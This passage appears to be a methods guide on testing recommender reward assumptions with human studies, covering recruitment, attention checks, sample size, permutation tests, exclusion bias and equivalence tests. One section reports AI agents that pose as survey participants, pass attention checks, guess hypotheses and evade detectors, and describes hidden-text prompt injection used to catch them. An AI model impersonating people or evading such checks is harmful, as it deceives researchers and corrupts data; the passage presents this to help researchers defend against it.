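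Picking the most-liked comics keeps the quality fairly even, which suits a test of stationarity but would be a mistake in a test of signal validity. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, and when every item has a high reward signal, there is little variation to compare with enjoyment, as happened with MovieLens's top predictions. To test signal validity, the researcher should draw items from the whole range of the reward signal, including some that the algorithm would rarely show.

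### Choosing the participants

Leqi and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. Crowdworkers are quick to recruit, but they take part for money and are used to rating things, so they may differ from people who open an app because they want to laugh. Nobody can repeat the study on the same platform because it closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Prolific and CloudResearch Connect offer similar services.

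A panel is a group of people who have signed up with a survey company to take part in studies. If the company knows their age, region and so on, the researcher can match the sample to the product's intended users on those traits. This doesn't guarantee that the sample will share the users' tastes, and some panel members answer surveys so often that they are effectively crowdworkers.

A company can recruit its existing users, who have the relevant tastes and habits, and with their permission link their answers to its logs. But those who volunteer may be unusually keen, as may the few MovieLens members who answered the prompts about films. The sample also leaves out people who quit because they disliked the recommendations, and a new product has no users to recruit.

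Crowdworkers or panel members are good enough for an early test of whether an assumption can fail. If a launch depends on the result, it is worth the extra effort to recruit existing users. In both cases, the researcher should ask participants how often they use this kind of product before assigning them to a condition, since heavy and light users may react differently.

### Designing the interface

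Participants tend to answer near 5 when a slider starts there, which is another case of anchoring. Leqi and colleagues therefore kept their 9-point slider transparent until the participant clicked on it. This also prevents researchers from mistaking an untouched slider for a deliberate 5. In the group that chose its own comics, the five genre buttons had the same colour and appeared in random order. With a fixed order, a habit of clicking the top button could have looked like a preference for that button's genre.

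Participants had to wait at least ten seconds before submitting a response to each comic. This prevented the fastest clicking, but the waits added up to only 500 seconds, so somebody who wasn't reading could still finish the comics in under ten minutes.

The software also saved each participant's place so they could resume after a lost connection. This matters more than in an ordinary survey because the study is about how one item affects the next, and anyone who started again would see the early comics twice. Recording the length of each interruption would also be sensible, since a long break may renew a person's interest in a tedious series.

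Participants didn't know which of the seven ways of picking comics the software had assigned to them. If they had known, those with an "intelligent" algorithm might have rated its choices more generously. The assignment couldn't be hidden completely, though, because people who chose their own comics knew they were choosing.

### Demand effects and paid attention

Demand effects occur when participants give the answers they think the researcher wants. Someone who sees ten office comics in a row may guess that the study is about boredom and rate the later ones lower. The ratings would then look like satiation even if she enjoyed the tenth comic as much as the first.

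Researchers can make the study's purpose harder to guess by assigning each participant to only one condition and describing the task neutrally, for instance as "rating some comics". They can also ask participants at the end what they thought it was about. If most guessed correctly, the result is less trustworthy.

The wording of questions matters too. After showing participants the comics, Leqi and colleagues asked, "Do you feel that the sequence of recommendations captured your preferences well?" In one group the comics followed a fixed rotation that ignored participants' scores, yet 31 of its 40 members (77.5%) said yes. Some may have liked the variety, but politeness probably played a part. A scale from "very badly" to "very well" would at least make it easier to give a negative answer.

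Payment affects what people do as well as what they say. A participant who has to rate all fifty comics gains nothing by skipping one. Suppose she would spend 3 seconds on a dull comic and 21 seconds on a good one at home. With a ten-second minimum, the study would record 10 and 21 seconds, so the good comic's viewing time would be about twice the dull one's instead of seven times. Clicks and viewing times from such a study can't substitute for the product's reward signal, even if participants rate their enjoyment honestly.

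One solution is to take the reward signal from natural use and collect only the enjoyment scores in the study. Another is to pay people for a fixed period, say twenty minutes, and let them skip items freely. Afterwards, the researcher shows them a random selection of the items they opened and those they skipped, and asks them to score each one. This method shows how much people would have enjoyed the items they skipped, but not when they would have stopped using the app for the evening.

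### What attention checks detect and miss

After each comic, Leqi and colleagues included an attention check, a question that anyone paying attention should get right. It asked about something objective, such as the number of characters in the comic. Of the 360 people who finished, 316 got at least 70% of these questions right and stayed in the analysis. They also seem to have read the comics, because when the researchers later showed them three comics and asked whether they had seen them before, average accuracy was between 90% and 93% in every group. But a person can count the characters correctly and then put the enjoyment slider anywhere, so the checks don't show that the scores were sincere.

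The number of people who fail depends heavily on the check. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* cites failure rates of 5–9% for simple checks and about 60% for demanding ones, and its own two checks removed 616 of 2,000 participants. In a study of recommendations, a sample that has passed strict checks may not resemble the product's users, because many people scroll through a feed half-attentively. Excluding people after they have seen different items can also bias the comparison between groups.

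Participants' answers can reveal carelessness. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* uses a statistical model to estimate the share of careless respondents from answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire. Half of the items are worded negatively, so anyone who agrees with every item contradicts themselves. Enjoyment scores have no such opposites, but the researcher needs participants to rate some comics twice anyway to measure reliability, and can use these repeat ratings to check for carelessness too. A large difference between the two scores is a warning sign. Giving every comic the same score is weaker evidence, because some people are indifferent to comics.

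Some participants deliberately deceive researchers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that researcher Leib Litman found people trading advice on how to infiltrate surveys and buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs. He concluded that what looks like a bot is often a person in another country who speaks little English and wants the money.

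### Language models that answer surveys

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that attention checks worked well when the main worry was human error, but language models can follow complex instructions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and education. It can interpret images, simulate mouse movements and make plausible typing mistakes. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks 300 times each, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Running the agent cost about $0.05 per survey, while a typical survey pays participants $1.50.

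The agent also showed demand effects. Westwood gave it an experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a non-democracy than on a democracy. The agent correctly guessed the hypothesis in over 84% of trials. Its support was 57% for striking a non-democracy and 23% for striking a democracy, compared with 50% and 41% in an earlier study of people.

Such answers could do more damage than random ones. Suppose that people's enjoyment truly differs by 0.5 points between two orders of the same comics, and that agents supply a fifth of the responses in each group. If the agents score both orders alike, the researcher will observe a difference of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. If they guess the hypothesis and produce a difference of 2 points, the observed difference will be 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 points, which overstates the true one.

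Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many agents take part in real studies. For speed, he took most of the answers straight from the model, bypassing the software that imitates typing and mouse movements. He separately demonstrated the full agent completing a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a real agent would also need an account with a believable history, and that platforms such as Prolific watch accounts over time for suspicious patterns. The objection is reasonable, although one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

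*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint funded by Prolific, is one of two 2026 studies that tried to count AI agents in online surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the detector had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and hadn't let outside researchers examine the detector.

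In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The researchers used the five that worked well to compare seven online sources of participants.

| Source of responses | Number of responses | Failed at least one of the five tests |
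|---|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

People who paste in answers they have looked up can also fail, so these percentages don't measure the share of AI agents. The samples are also small, and 6.0% of the Prolific sample is only 12 people. Still, both studies found Mechanical Turk by far the worst, which casts some doubt on older data from it. But Leqi and colleagues published their study in 2023, before agents of this kind were widely available.

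The best single test in the study by Zhang and colleagues measured typing behavior, including speed, rhythm and pasting. It caught every commercial agent that had only simple instructions and flagged none of the people surveyed in person. Two other tests used "prompt injection", hiding an instruction in transparent text that an agent reads but a person can't see. Another used a "reverse shibboleth", a task that is easy for a language model but very hard for most people. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, a commercial bot detector. Agents working alone failed at least one test every time, even with detailed instructions on avoiding detection. When a person helped, the tests caught one commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas, in only 66.7% of runs.

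An expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that always passed them, though it didn't attempt reCAPTCHA. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, while participants received $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent couldn't earn money, but this depends on the fee. The comics study paid $7.50, so the agent would have made a small profit there, unless fifty comics cost more to process than Zhang and colleagues' survey.

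Someone who only moves a slider produces no typing to analyse, so a study of recommendations should include at least one short written answer, such as a reason for liking a particular item. Response times alone aren't enough to identify bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested that patterns in response times pointed to bots in its Prolific data, but the researchers later accepted that these patterns couldn't establish that bots were present.

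Real participants may also ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. It cites another study in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used language models after the researchers asked them not to. Asking participants not to use chatbots and blocking copy and paste reduce the problem somewhat. The problem is probably smaller for enjoyment scores, because moving a slider is less work than consulting a chatbot.

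Choosing the source of participants carefully may help more than adding tests. Westwood advises researchers to ask panel companies how they recheck identities, whether they check locations, and how many surveys each member has completed in the past day, week and month. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting in two stages, with a first study open to many people and a main study limited to those who gave good data in the first. This selection happens before anyone enters a condition, so it can't bias the comparison between conditions, though it does narrow the range of people in the study. A small in-person session is the safest check.

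### Can language models replace the raters?

Language models can also rate items openly, as simulated participants. In a day, thousands of them can go through every possible order of items without annoying anyone. This is attractive where a bad experience does lasting harm. As Hsu and colleagues note, a newcomer to a music service goes through the introductory questions only once, so the service can't repeat them if its algorithm is poor. The results can also be useful. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) mentions two preprints in which simulated users' results matched the direction of past A/B tests 70–80% of the time.

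Jung and An tested such predictions on headlines from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. They used 2,892 pairs in which one headline clearly got more clicks. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, picked the winner 53.7% of the time when asked which headline it would click, barely above chance. After training on clicks from earlier tests, it picked the winner 86.5% of the time. Anthropic's much stronger Opus 5.5, without that training, was right 72.1% of the time, slightly less often than a simple text classifier trained on the earlier pairs.

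The 86.5% was measured only on the most clearly separated pair in each experiment. When the trained model had to pick the best of all the headlines tested together, about four on average, it succeeded 46.1% of the time. Training added 20 percentage points for likes on short videos, but on news clicks the trained model only matched an untrained model that could see the reader's history. No text-only model did much better than chance on watch time.

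Even a model that predicted clicks perfectly would be useless as a rater in a test of signal validity, because the test would compare clicks with predicted clicks. An untrained model might better match what people say they like. For instance, the small untrained model favoured headlines phrased as questions, although these got fewer clicks. But Jung and An didn't ask readers what they preferred, so their results can't show whether either kind of model can predict what people enjoy.

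Studies comparing models' answers with people's have had mixed results. Jung and An cite a study in which role-playing models reproduced the correlations between answers on personality scales. They also cite SimBench, a collection of 20 data sets on which the best models scored only 40.80 out of 100 for matching the answers of groups of people. A review of more than 100 simulation studies found that models often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size. In another study, simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy. This is a serious weakness in a rater, which has to notice what people dislike.

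Simulators trained on data from a product's own users are more convincing, but a team that hasn't launched has no such data. Hsu and colleagues could build theirs because an earlier version of the introductory questions was already in use, and most of the people who had answered them went on to use the service for an extended period.

Simulated raters are therefore best for rehearsing a study, where they can help a team find broken software, confusing instructions and items worth testing. The review of simulation studies discusses correcting simulated answers with human data from a similar setting, but a team that does this still has to recruit people. The need for human participants is especially clear when testing stationarity, because none of the behaviours that Jung and An examined involved a person getting tired of something.

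### Consent, payment and privacy

Participants should know before they start what they will see, how long it will take, what the software records and that they can stop. They don't need to know the hypothesis, and telling them would encourage demand effects. Hiding which algorithm picks a participant's items isn't deceptive if the consent form explains that different people get items picked in different ways. The experimenters who secretly switched supermarket shoppers' jams did deceive them, because they led them to believe something false. Such deception needs a good reason, approval from an ethics committee and an explanation afterwards (a debriefing).

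If a study hides instructions for AI agents in transparent text, a blind participant's screen reader may read them aloud, and a person who follows them will look like a bot. Researchers who use this test should offer another way to take part.

A captured feed is harder to check for harmful content than a stock of comics, and an algorithm that learns from reactions may show more and more of whatever upsets people. Participants should be able to skip an item or leave without losing the pay they have earned. Researchers can also check responses for signs of distress and give participants links to local support services, as they did in *‘For the First Time, I Felt Seen’*, a survey of autistic young adults about social media.

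Pay should cover people's time and never depend on their opinions. Leqi and colleagues paid the equivalent of more than $15 an hour, but participants had to answer enough attention checks correctly to get the full amount. Under such a rule, at the 2.4% failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found in person, about 24 of every 1,000 genuine participants would lose money because they were mistaken for bots. On platforms that track approval rates, a rejection can also shut people out of later studies. It is fairer to pay anyone who plausibly took part and exclude doubtful responses from the analysis under a rule written in advance.

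Captured feeds contain posts by people who haven't agreed to take part. They can also reveal a participant's politics, health or sexuality. The extension should record only the posts the study needs, leave out private messages and posts from private accounts, and run only when the participant starts it. The researcher should store names separately and delete the raw feeds by a fixed date. Participants should be able to inspect what the extension has captured and remove posts. Removed posts are unlikely to be a random selection, so the researcher should count them.

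Some defences against AI agents reduce participants' privacy. Rilla and colleagues suggest spoken answers or webcam recordings, which are harder to fake but also identify the participant. Published data can also identify participants. The scores from the comics study reveal little about anyone, since they all concern the same small set of comics. But replacing names with numbers may not protect people whose feeds a researcher has captured, because the list of accounts a person follows can be enough to identify them.

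## Choosing the sample size and analysing the data

When forty people each rate ten comics, the most common mistake in analysing the data is to treat the 400 ratings as independent. Some people enjoy nearly every comic and others hardly any, so a researcher can roughly guess the rest of a person's ratings from the first few. An eleventh rating from the same person therefore adds less information than a first rating from someone new.

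### How much information the ratings contain

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike the members of a group are. Medical researchers use it for patients of the same clinic, and *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* gives the usual definition. In a study of recommendations, each participant is a "group" of ratings:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

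The variance between people measures how much their average ratings differ, and the variance within people measures how much each person's ratings vary around their own average. If the ICC is 0, two ratings by the same person are no more alike than two ratings by different people. If it is 1, each person gives every item the same score.

When people give m ratings each, the similarity between a person's ratings multiplies the variance of the overall average by the design effect:

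design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With ten ratings per person and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. This means 400 ratings from 40 people carry as much information as 400 / 3.7 ≈ 108 independent ratings. If each person sees only one of two conditions, an analysis that treats all 400 ratings as independent will make the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) too small by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time will then give one about 31% of the time.

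To avoid this, the researcher has to base the analysis on the unit of randomisation, which is whatever the study randomly assigns to a condition (here, the participant). The simplest method is to average each person's ratings and compare the 40 averages. A regression on all 400 ratings also works if it clusters the standard errors by participant to account for the similarity between one person's ratings. If a single bandit learns from everybody in a condition, even the participants aren't independent, because each person's scores affect what the others see.

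According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most ICCs for groups of people lie between 0.00 and 0.20. Ratings by one person are probably more alike than exam results in one class, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess, but an estimate from a small pilot study is better. Since a pilot gives only a rough figure, it is sensible to repeat the calculation with several ICCs. At an ICC of 0.1, the 400 ratings would be equivalent to about 211 independent ones, and at 0.5 to only about 73.

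### How many participants a study needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where SD is the standard deviation of the participants' average scores and d is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. If SD is 1.1 points and d is 0.3, the study needs about 211 people per group, or 422 in all. Halving d to 0.15 would quadruple these numbers.

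An experiment with groups of 40, about the size of most groups in the comics study, would have only a 23% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 at this standard deviation. The true difference would have to be about 0.7 for the experiment to have 80% power.

Asking each person for more ratings helps only up to a point. Suppose the SD of 1.1 is for averages of ten ratings and the ICC is 0.3.

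| Ratings per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 570 |
| 10 | 211 |
| 50 | 179 |
| Unlimited | 171 |

Collecting ten ratings from each participant instead of one greatly reduces the number of participants needed. Increasing from ten to fifty helps little, because the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people, which extra ratings from the same people can't reduce. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* makes the same point about trials in schools and hospitals, where the number of groups usually matters more than their size. A study that needs long sequences to test whether people get bored should still use them, but the researcher shouldn't count on them to make up for a small sample.

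### Showing each person one condition or both

In a between-participant design, each person sees one condition. In a within-participant design, each person sees both and the researcher analyses the difference between that person's two averages. Someone who rates everything generously does so in both conditions, so her generosity cancels out. If the two averages have a correlation of ρ, the required sample is

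n in all = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − ρ) / d²

With ρ = 0.7 and the other figures as before, the study needs about 64 people instead of 422. Each person does twice as much work, but the total work is still much less.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, found a similar gain in real data. They reanalysed a survey in which 453 people stated their support for government spending on "welfare" and, separately, on "assistance to the poor", in random order. The standard error of the wording effect was 0.033 with both answers and 0.070 with only each person's first answer. A researcher who used only first answers would need more than four times as many people to get the same precision as with both.

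The drawback is carry-over, where the first condition affects responses to the second. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, give the example of people who solve problems first in silence and then with music. If they do better with music, the reason may be that they have had more practice. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which a random half of the participants get the conditions in the opposite order. But this removes carry-over from the estimate only if the carry-over is the same in both orders, and Ho and Min note that researchers often can't verify this beforehand.

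Suppose people truly enjoy a high-signal feed 0.3 points more than a low-signal feed. Those who see the high-signal feed first find the other one dull by comparison and score it 0.2 points lower than they otherwise would. Those who start with the low-signal feed score both feeds normally. The difference is then 0.3 between the feeds people saw first and 0.5 between those they saw second. The pooled estimate is 0.4, which is too high by half of the carry-over gap:

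pooled estimate = true effect + gap / 2

Recruiting more people won't remove the extra 0.1. It will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong number.

Liu and Zhang show that it works badly to test for a carry-over gap and pool the data if the result is not significant. In the survey, a comparison of first answers had 80% power to detect a wording effect of 0.20 points, but the carry-over test had the same power only for a gap of 0.34. When Liu and Zhang altered the data to create a gap of 0.20, the test did not detect it. In calculations based on this survey, the procedure's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 43.3% of the time when the gap was 0.19.

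They recommend arguing from the subject matter that the gap should be small, then reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. If the pooled estimate is t times its standard error, that size is

smallest gap that removes significance = 2 × (1 − 1.96 / t) × pooled estimate

For t = 6, the gap would have to be 1.35 times the estimated effect. In the eight papers Liu and Zhang examined, the estimated gap averaged 0.35 times the effect and the threshold averaged 1.17, so most of the conclusions look safe. Ho and Min are more cautious and advise against using within-participant designs to estimate average effects unless practical constraints force the choice. In that case, they suggest a break between conditions (a "washout period"). Liu and Zhang's position seems more reasonable for a test of signal validity with short, unrelated items, since watching a cooking video probably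 has little effect on how much someone enjoys the next travel video.

When the question is about history, however, the researcher has to give each participant only one order, which requires a larger sample. To test stationarity, for example, a researcher might compare ten office comics in a row with the same ten spread among other comics. Participants who have read them in a row already know all ten jokes and may be sick of the series, so they can't then read them spread out as fresh readers would. A washout period doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how long boredom lasts, and a break long enough to end it would also remove the effect being studied.

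### Permutation tests

After collecting the data, the researcher has to find out how easily chance could have produced the observed difference. A permutation test does this without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve:

1. Average each participant's scores, so that each person has one number.
2. Calculate the difference between the means of the two groups.
3. Shuffle the condition labels among the participants, keeping the group sizes the same, and calculate the difference again.
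4. Repeat this for every possible division of the participants, or for several thousand random ones.
5. Find the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the original, in either direction. This is the p-value.

Suppose four people who saw a varied order have average scores of 8, 7, 6 and 4, and four who saw a repetitive order have 5, 3, 2 and 1. The group means are 6.25 and 2.75, a difference of 3.5. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four. Four of them give a difference of 3.5 or more in either direction: the actual division, the one that swaps the people who scored 4 and 5, and the same two divisions with the groups reversed. The p-value is 4/70, or about 0.057. If the order had no effect on anyone's score, random assignment would produce a difference this large about once in 17 studies.

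The researcher must shuffle the labels between people, not between ratings. If these eight people had given ten ratings each, shuffling all 80 would repeat the mistake made with the 400 ratings. Both shuffled groups would contain a mixture of everyone's scores, so their means would hardly ever differ by 3.5, and the p-value would be close to zero.

Leqi and colleagues correctly shuffled participants, using 10,000 random divisions. But they calculated their confidence intervals with a bootstrap (recalculating the difference from random redraws of the data) that redrew individual ratings instead of people, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

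The shuffle should copy the original randomisation in other ways too. If the researcher assigned daily and occasional comic readers separately, the labels should move only within each group. In a within-participant study, the researcher randomised the order of the conditions, so the researcher should shuffle that order.

### Allowing for differences between items

Averaging each person's scores hides the fact that the items are also a sample. A mixed model keeps every rating and estimates both kinds of variation:

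score(i, j) = b₀ + b₁ × condition + u(i) + v(j) + error(i, j)

Here score(i, j) is person i's rating of item j, b₀ is the average score in the comparison condition, and b₁ is the effect of the other condition. u(i) is how far person i's ratings tend to lie above or below the average, and v(j) is the same quantity for item j. The model treats the people and items in the study as random draws from larger populations and estimates how much each varies. The researcher can also calculate the ICC from these variances, as *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* did for past medical trials.

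Item effects matter most when the conditions contain different items, as in many tests of signal validity. Suppose a researcher compares five videos with high watch time and five with low watch time, and the videos' true average enjoyment has a standard deviation of 0.8 within each set. The choice of videos alone then gives the difference in mean enjoyment a standard error of 0.8 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.51, and adding participants doesn't reduce it. Using forty videos of each kind would reduce it to 0.18. The software can show each participant a random selection of the 80.

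If both groups see the same comics in different orders, v(j) largely cancels out. But repetition may spoil some comics more than others, so a researcher who wants to generalise beyond those comics should use a model that lets the effect of the condition vary by comic.

### Using ratings from before the experiment

A between-participant study can gain some of the precision of a within-participant one. Everyone rates a few items before the software assigns a condition, and the analysis includes each person's average rating of these items as a covariate, a variable that helps predict the outcome. If this baseline average correlates at r with the later scores, the unexplained variance falls to 1 − r² of its original value. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance to 51% and the required sample from 211 per group to about 108.

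Researchers have to collect the baseline ratings before assigning participants to conditions, because adjusting for a covariate that the condition has affected can bias the comparison. In a test of boredom, the ratings should also concern a different kind of item from the main test, or the repetition will begin for both groups during the warm-up.

### Testing several kinds of item

A study with five kinds of item may involve five tests. If none of the kinds has a real effect and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Holm's method keeps this probability at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

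| Kind of video | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Significant |
| Travel | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| Comedy | 0.020 | 0.0167 | Not significant; stop here |
| Sport | 0.030 | 0.0250 | Not significant |
| Music | 0.410 | 0.0500 | Not significant |

Without a correction, four of these results would count as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.01, so only the cooking result would count. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and detects more effects.

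Leqi and colleagues state Holm's rule correctly for an overall level of 0.1, but the thresholds in their worked example (0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1) are those of the Benjamini–Hochberg method. That method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, not the chance of having any. Holm's thresholds are 0.02, 0.025, 0.033, 0.05 and 0.1. The error doesn't change which of their five genres pass, but Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds would have let through four of the results in the table above.

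### Writing the analysis plan before seeing the data

No correction can account for tests that the researcher ran but didn't report. She might analyse the results with and without inattentive participants, for heavy and light users separately, and for two measures of enjoyment, which makes eight possible tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%. In practice they overlap, so the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

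To preregister a study, the researcher deposits a dated plan in a public archive before collecting data. The plan should state the reward assumption being tested, the measure of enjoyment, the conditions and the unit of randomisation. It should also say how many people will take part, which participants the analysis will exclude, which test is the main one, and what result would count against the assumption. The researcher can still explore the data afterwards if she labels those analyses as exploratory.

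The plan should also specify when recruitment will stop. Someone who checks the p-value at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Researchers who want to check early can use stricter thresholds, but they have to choose them in advance.

### Excluding participants without unbalancing the groups

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start. Excluding participants because of something that happened after assignment can undo this, even if the exclusion rule is the same for everyone.

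Suppose 100 people read comics in a varied order and 100 in a repetitive order. In each group, half are patient and half are easily bored. Patient readers give an average score of 6 in both orders, while easily bored readers give 5 in the varied order and 4 in the repetitive one. The true group averages are 5.5 and 5.0, so repetition lowers the average by half a point. Now suppose the researcher drops everyone who fails attention checks during the reading. Boredom makes people careless, so 40 of the easily bored readers fail in the repetitive order and only 10 in the varied one.

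| | Varied order | Repetitive order |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 readers | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| Readers who pass the checks | 90 | 60 |
| Their average | 5.56 | 5.67 |

Repetition now seems to increase enjoyment slightly, because the checks removed most of the people who suffered from it.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, use a real study to demonstrate the problem. Participants read a biography of a judge, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Among everyone who answered, this information lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. Among those who afterwards placed the judge close to their own politics, it seemed to raise support by 0.257 points. The information had led people to see the judge as more conservative,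 so the participants who felt close to her were more conservative in the group that received it than in the group that didn't.

Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals and found that 35 excluded people or adjusted the results based on something the treatment could have affected. Leqi and colleagues also placed their attention checks after each comic and give group sizes only for those who passed, so readers can't tell whether one order lost more people than another. Even equal numbers of failures wouldn't show that the groups were still comparable, because different kinds of people may fail in each group.

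Montgomery and colleagues recommend putting all attention checks before random assignment. In a study of recommendations, the checks fit well among the warm-up items that provide the baseline ratings, along with the short written answer that helps to detect AI agents. The researcher makes exclusions at that point, then analyses all remaining participants in their assigned conditions. Checks during the main task can still measure attention, but any analysis that drops people who failed them should be secondary.

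Some people will leave partway through the study, whatever the researcher does. One remedy that Montgomery and colleagues describe is to fill in the most extreme scores the missing people could have given. Suppose each group starts with 100 people and loses five, and those who remain average 5.3 in one group and 5.0 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Depending on the missing scores, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. This range is pessimistic, since it is unlikely that all five missing people in one group hated the items and all five in the other loved them. But because losing even a few people can create this much uncertainty, a study should assign people to groups as late as possible, after those who would lose interest in the first few minutes have left.

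### When the study finds no difference

Stationarity implies that the same items will be equally enjoyable in either order. Finding no significant difference between the orders does not show that this is true, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes that inference as a common mistake. A study with 40 people per group and an SD of 1.1 would miss a real difference of 0.3 about three times in four, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

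An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter, though no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher first chooses a margin, say 0.3 points, within which a difference would be unimportant. She then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One has to rule out a difference of +0.3 or more, and the other a difference of −0.3 or less. Both succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

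The table gives four possible results, all with an SD of 1.1 and a margin of 0.3. A difference is significant at the 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero.

| People per group | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.68 | −0.20 to 0.60 | Inconclusive |
| 250 | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.24 | −0.11 to 0.21 | Equivalent within the margin |
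| 250 | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.34 to 0.66 | Different by more than the margin |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Different, but by less than the margin |

In the study with 2,000 people per group, stationarity is strictly false, but an engineer could reasonably keep assuming it for these items. The study with 40 per group supports neither keeping nor dropping the assumption, so the engineer should collect more data.

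The margin has to be based on what matters to people. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of 9 mm. In a pilot, a researcher could have people rate pairs of sessions and say whether one was better, then find the difference in scores at which they begin to call one session better. She should set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any study can demonstrate equivalence if the margin is wide enough.

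Narrower equivalence margins require larger samples. If the true difference is zero, 80% power to show equivalence within 0.3 points requires about 230 people per group, and a margin of 0.2 points raises that to about 520.

For signal validity, the same mistake leads to the opposite conclusion. If that assumption holds, people will enjoy the high-signal items more, so an inconclusive study may look like a refutation. To show that the higher signal brings no worthwhile gain in enjoyment, the researcher has to rule out a gain as large as the margin. A single one-sided test is enough, because the assumption also fails if people enjoy the high-signal items less.

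## Testing whether enjoyment stays the same over repeated recommendations

If stationarity holds, people will enjoy ten office comics just as much on average whether they read them in a row or spread out among other comics. Leqi and colleagues tested this by showing two groups the same fifty comics in different orders. They concluded that any bandit algorithm used for recommendations should allow for changing preferences. Their design suits the question well, but the published figures support the conclusion less firmly than the paper suggests.

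### The same fifty comics in two orders

The five arms were the comic series *Baldo* (family), *The Argyle Sweater* (gag), *Lisa Benson* (conservative politics), *The Born Loser* (office) and *Nick Anderson* (liberal politics). Participants read fifty comics and rated each from 1 to 9. The software randomly assigned each participant to one of seven conditions. In one condition, participants chose the genre of each next comic themselves. In the other six, a bandit algorithm (four conditions) or a fixed order (two conditions) determined the genre. Each participant had a one-in-four chance of being assigned to the first condition and a one-in-eight chance for each of the others. The analysis covers the 316 people who passed the attention checks.

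The test of stationarity uses only the fixed orders. With the genres numbered 1 to 5 as listed above, they are:

- CYCLE: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then the same again, ten times in all
- REPEAT: ten comics from genre 2, then ten each from 1, 3, 4 and 5

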